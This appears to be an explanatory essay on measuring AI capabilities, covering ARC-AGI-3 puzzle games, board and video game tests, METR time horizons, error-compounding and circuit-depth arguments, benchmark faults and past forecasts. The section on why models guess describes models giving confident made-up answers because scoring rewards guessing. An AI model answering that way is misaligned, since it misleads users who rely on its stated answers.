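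By November 2026, the best models had saturated the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Other models were far behind, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.1%. The list does not give the harness used for each score, and it evidently mixes them. Its figure for GPT-6 is close to Astra's result with reasoning kept, while its figure for GPT-5.6 matches the result from the standard harness. Differences between the listed scores may therefore come partly from the harnesses.

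Action counts also leave out cost. Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

The scores show that the best models can work out unfamiliar rules efficiently. At its highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games are small, have fixed rules, and respond the same way every time, so ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence.

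### Getting better with practice

In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns a game's rules over a few levels. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether models can keep improving over many hours of play. The models played part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, 10 or 30 times in a row. This part takes a person two to four hours. Epoch gave the models the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and told them to take notes and aim for the best score in the last fifth of the games.

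In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved after their first games, which were reasonable and probably better than many beginners' would be. They stayed far below the 20 points out of 21 that an experienced player scores.

Mistakes remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to mistakes and can play about 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts about five. The models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the threats around them. They also tried few kinds of deck, although most of the games were for practice and a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one.

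Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 points. A later version with more specific steps helped more. The models could apparently make some use of good advice, but their own notes did not contain it.

Newer models overtook this result within months. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten games. The useful measure is the improvement from the first games to the last, since a model could start with a high score if similar games were in its training data.

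### Slay the Spire and Portal

In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower and builds a deck of cards along the way. The route, cards and enemies change from game to game, so a model cannot memorise a solution, although its training data may well include strategy advice. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, Epoch's test based on the game. The best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, frontier models could barely win at all.

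Win rates over many games are much better evidence than a single finished run, and the two settings separate basic competence from expert play. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, describes another study at the hardest setting, which included GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models struggled in the second half of the game and often died because they had played too safely. A player who avoids dangerous fights early misses rewards needed later.

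A specialist program does far better. 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* that a neural network won 90 of 100 games with one character at the hardest setting. It learned by playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. The network cannot do anything else, so skill at a game is evidence of general ability only if the player was not built for that game.

GPT-5.6 Sol had less chance to memorise Slay the Spire 2 than the first game, because the sequel came out after the model's training data ends. OpenAI points to a randomised challenge in the sequel that the model won, but this was a single win, and knowledge of the first game probably helped.

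In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game in which the player makes linked holes in walls and floors and moves through them. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the game paused whenever the model was thinking, so slow reasoning did not hurt its play. KOCPC adds that the model received a screenshot, the character's coordinates and the camera angle at the start of each turn, and that it had no walkthrough or web search. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at normal prices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

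Astra's navigation of Portal's three-dimensional space over thousands of actions is impressive, but the puzzles were not new to the model. tbreak points out that the game's rooms and solutions are thoroughly documented, so the run does not show that Astra could solve an unfamiliar game of the same kind. CozyBlaze, who ran it, does not call it a benchmark.

Minecraft is a little better in this respect, because it generates a new world for each game. *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* (Leong, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents finished the game without human help or changes to it. The landscape would have been new to them, but guides to Minecraft are widely available.

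### Whether games predict useful work

Epoch argues that learning a game resembles learning a job because both require working out from experience what succeeds. A model that can do this could become useful at work it starts out doing badly. It could also acquire dangerous abilities after its release, which pre-release tests would miss. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that the benchmark's games combine the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that agents face in real tasks.

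Games can also expose faults that affect other long tasks. OpenAI traced the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 to discarded reasoning, which could hold back an agent in any long task.

The evidence that game scores predict performance at work is weaker. Results do not always carry over even from one game to another. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 but was the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, though some of that difference probably comes from the harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

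GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but TNW reports that the two models tied on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability. Astra did better on long knowledge tasks and worse by about the same amount on a test weighted by economic value. A huge gain on unfamiliar puzzles can evidently come without a similar gain in useful work.

In October, the best models were already winning most games of Slay the Spire at the easiest setting. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate jobs at Epoch. A game signals when the player has won, but a research article has no such signal, and a draft can look finished while it is still poor.

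Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' success in Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in the benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in battle success, so the researchers call battling nearly unrelated to those benchmarks. That conclusion is too strong, because the average correlation between battle success and a benchmark score was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77, and 16 models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

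Even a correlation of zero could mean either that battles measure a valuable skill that other tests miss, such as recovering from a mistake against an opponent, or that they measure a skill that matters only in Pokémon. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether adding battle scores to the other benchmark scores improves predictions of how well models do real jobs.

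## Whether the limits are temporary

People who call a weakness temporary usually mean that a later model won't have it. One can test this claim by checking whether the failure rate falls as new models come out, whether it does so without a fix aimed at the particular test, and whether it becomes low enough for users to rely on the model.

The table compares an earlier and a later OpenAI model on the same task.

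| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint met, one to three per prompt | GPT-4: 76.9% | GPT-5: 95.9% |
| Four-digit products without written steps | GPT-5.2: 33.2% | GPT-5.5: 98.5% |
| Keywords included, from a list of 500 | GPT-4.1: 48.9% | GPT-5.5: about 99% |
| Document content left after 20 edits | GPT-5: 48.3% | GPT-5.4: 71.5% |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games, standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% |

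All five meet the first requirement. Over-editing is less clear, since Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger repairs than Opus 4.6.

The second requirement is hard for outsiders to check, because companies seldom disclose what they train their models on. The first row probably does not meet it, since developers often train models on the types of constraint that IFEval uses.

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the job. One that gets 98.5% of multiplications right is good enough for a rough estimate, but it would get an invoice with 100 multiplications entirely right only 22% of the time.

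### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it relies on experts' estimates or on completion times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

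P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon.

METR's original paper, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026, and the best public models had reached 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

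The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

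Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The similar difficulty of these shorter tasks can't explain the horizon's growth since March 2025, when it was already about an hour.

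The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Most involve software, they come with complete instructions, and a program can mark them. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

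Figures from companies' own work are also much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. His ratios imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's results. The size of the gap is doubtful because that extrapolation uses a general index of ability, not a METR measurement, but some gap is to be expected because real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including these two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

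### Why 99.9% is so much further away than 50%

A model can have a long horizon at 50% success and still be unreliable on short tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the horizon *h* is the half-life:

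P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person *h* minutes, the longest task it completes with probability *p* takes a person *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) minutes. This is the formula for a chain of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps.

The second column of the table shows it applied to an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50%. The third shows how long each of the other horizons would take to reach one hour if they doubled every 3.6 months.

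| Success rate | Horizon | Time to reach one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | – |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 6 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 10 months |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 34 months |

Even with very fast progress, it could take nearly three years to get from an agent that fails about half of its hour-long tasks to one that fails one in a thousand.

Later data do not fit a constant failure rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data which found that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. It used the Weibull distribution,

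P(success) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the time scale and *k* = 1 gives a constant failure rate. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6, and for people about 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon would manage only 2.6 minutes at 90% and 3 seconds at 99%.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant failure rate would predict 44 minutes for 80% success, while the Weibull curve predicts 21, which is closer to METR's figure.

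The failure rate could fall over the course of a task even if agents don't get better as they work. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the agents still succeeding after an hour are mostly on tasks that suit them. METR's results for GPT-5 are consistent with this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably.

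METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that the true 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that an agent's true rate is above 99%. But the measurement would work only if far fewer than 1% of the tasks were faulty. If 2% were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

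METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. Ord's post gives this some support, since *k* has hardly changed over the years while λ has grown. If that continues, models will eventually reach high reliability, though late. But the assumption is untested at 99.9%, where rare kinds of failure matter most.

### Do small errors have to compound?

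In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token after another are bound to fail on long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the model can't get back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With one error in a thousand tokens, a 5,000-token answer would be correct 0.7% of the time.

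The formula that Bie and colleagues credit to LeCun describes some failures well, and it roughly fits close carries in long sums. A model that writes only the answer cannot correct a wrong digit, so both of LeCun's assumptions more or less hold.

They don't hold for a model that can check its work. Suppose it catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm. The formula becomes

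(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

If *c* is 99%, the same 5,000-token answer is correct 95% of the time. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to models' improved ability to adapt to mistakes. The Navier–Stokes proof is a more extreme case, since the agents would have had essentially no chance of success at a rate of even one irreparable error per million tokens.

LeCun's argument therefore does not hold for every long task, but it still applies when errors go unnoticed, for example when a model wrongly changes an amount in a document it has edited many times.

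### What a single pass can compute

Another argument concerns the network's fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if the layers can be very wide. Such circuits can do many operations at once but only a limited number in sequence.

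Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row by following a list of written instructions. Computer scientists believe but have not proved that finding the final order is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for lists of every length, and more training won't help.

The best reply also comes from Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that writing out intermediate steps removes much of the limit. A transformer can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement and read it back before the next. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include nearly every practical calculation.

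Addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so the theorem's limit on depth does not by itself prevent a network from multiplying long numbers in one pass. But ordinary training doesn't find a network that does so reliably. The results on chain of thought likewise prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The limit on a single pass is a permanent feature of the design, but it restricts users only when a model has to answer immediately. Progress is slower in that case. Ward and colleagues found that the time horizon without written reasoning doubles only about once a year.

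Song and colleagues use "fundamental" more broadly, for failures such as sticking to a learned habit after the rules have changed. They attribute these failures to the way attention spreads over a complex input and to training on next-token prediction. Both causes are plausible, but a failure that many trained models share may come from their similar training rather than their architecture. An agent made a small model add 30-digit numbers by rewriting its weights, so a model's failure at a task after training doesn't prove that its design makes the task impossible.

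### Why models guess

A model that sometimes fails is much easier to rely on if it flags uncertain answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often don't. Part of the cause is the first stage of training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. The paper calculates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

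Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess.

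Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *c*, and deducting *c*/(1 − *c*) points for a wrong answer. If *c* is 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains on average

*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so guessing below the threshold no longer pays.

The paper argues that models do not have to make things up, though people often cite it as proof that they always will. A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, and the incentive to guess comes from a scoring rule that people can change. GPT-6 Astra gave no false proofs in 168 responses, which suggests that developers can make a great deal of progress on this. Gemini 4 Argon scored much lower on the same kind of test, which suggests that the progress does not happen automatically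 as models get better at mathematics.

The remedy also requires the model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. When Qwen3-8B rated its own chance of following an instruction, the ratings were hardly better than random.

### Fixing one flaw at a time

Bie and colleagues accept that developers could probably fix the addition errors with tools or special training. They worry that models have many weaknesses nobody has anticipated, and that correcting each one after it is found won't produce a reliable general system.

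There is good evidence that fixing a limit in one setting may not fix it in others. A model trained on IFEval's constraints did far worse on unfamiliar ones. A fix can also come with a new fault. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was better at unusual instructions but worse at questions with no correct option. Song and colleagues note that biases developers have reduced in one context often return in another.

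However, many of the improvements have been too broad to come from separate fixes for individual tasks. Written reasoning raised scores in long arithmetic, proofs and most kinds of instruction following at once. Probably no one trained GPT-5.5 specifically to put 5,000 required keywords into a business report, either. In July 2026, Epoch AI cited models' failure to improve with practice at a board game as evidence that they were still fairly limited by their training data, but within months newer models were improving at the same game.

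The gains are uneven, however. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers can use them for reinforcement learning. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. This fits METR's weaker results on tasks that need judgment.

Most of the failures in arithmetic, word limits and unwanted edits should be fairly easy to reduce, because a program can detect them. Some may persist because companies have put their effort elsewhere. For example, a user who needs a long sum can use a calculator, so companies have little reason to teach a model to do without one. Failures to meet requirements such as keeping the tone of a document will probably be harder to reduce, because even the judges that researchers use are unreliable.

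### How tests mislead

Benchmarks can make models look better or worse than they are, and SWE-bench Verified did both. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source programs, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. It was the standard measure of coding ability for a long time, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was no longer useful.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Those roughly 82 problems made up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the original solutions, which means they had seen some of the problems in training, and this raises scores. Once the best models were close to the maximum, the effects of faulty tests and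 memorized solutions could easily outweigh any real difference in skill.

Passing the hidden tests was also too low a standard. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions.

A saturated benchmark can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. The November update added longer tasks.

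Researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness can make models look worse than they are by using a poor prompt, an old model or a condition that users rarely meet. For example, Qwen3.5-397B scored zero on multiplication problems when it was given no worked examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on puzzle games with a harness that deleted its reasoning. Papers can also take so long to appear that the models in them are already obsolete. Testing a model without tools is still useful for learning how the network calculates, but it is a poor guide to how often a customer will receive a wrong total.

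### Predictions that have come due

Sceptics have often been wrong about particular tasks. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using this kind of model in 2028. That date has not arrived, but by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

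Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The list includes mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. AI has made great progress on all three, but "almost any" and "bug-free" are hard conditions to meet. Other items, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, depend on human judgment. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if he is wrong about particular abilities.

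Optimists have more often been wrong about dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, with an estimated horizon of around 12 hours.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, had a mixed record. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's page noted that the scenario had put the top SWE-bench score at 85% by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. But in November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this several months ahead of the scenario. The two results measure different things, and METR's estimate is very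 uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for a surprise. In January 2026, her median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote that she had been much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, very close to her first forecast. The second forecast may have been less wrong than it looks, because the year was not quite over and the new tasks were harder than the ones she had in mind.

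METR's long-run forecast now seems too conservative. The original trend implied that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 27 hours would take 2.6 more doublings, or about nine or ten months at the recent rate and a year and a half at the old one. Both estimates are for a 50% success rate. The early forecasts for Pokémon were wrong because a single missing skill could stop a run for months, and an average over many separate tasks can hide such an obstacle.
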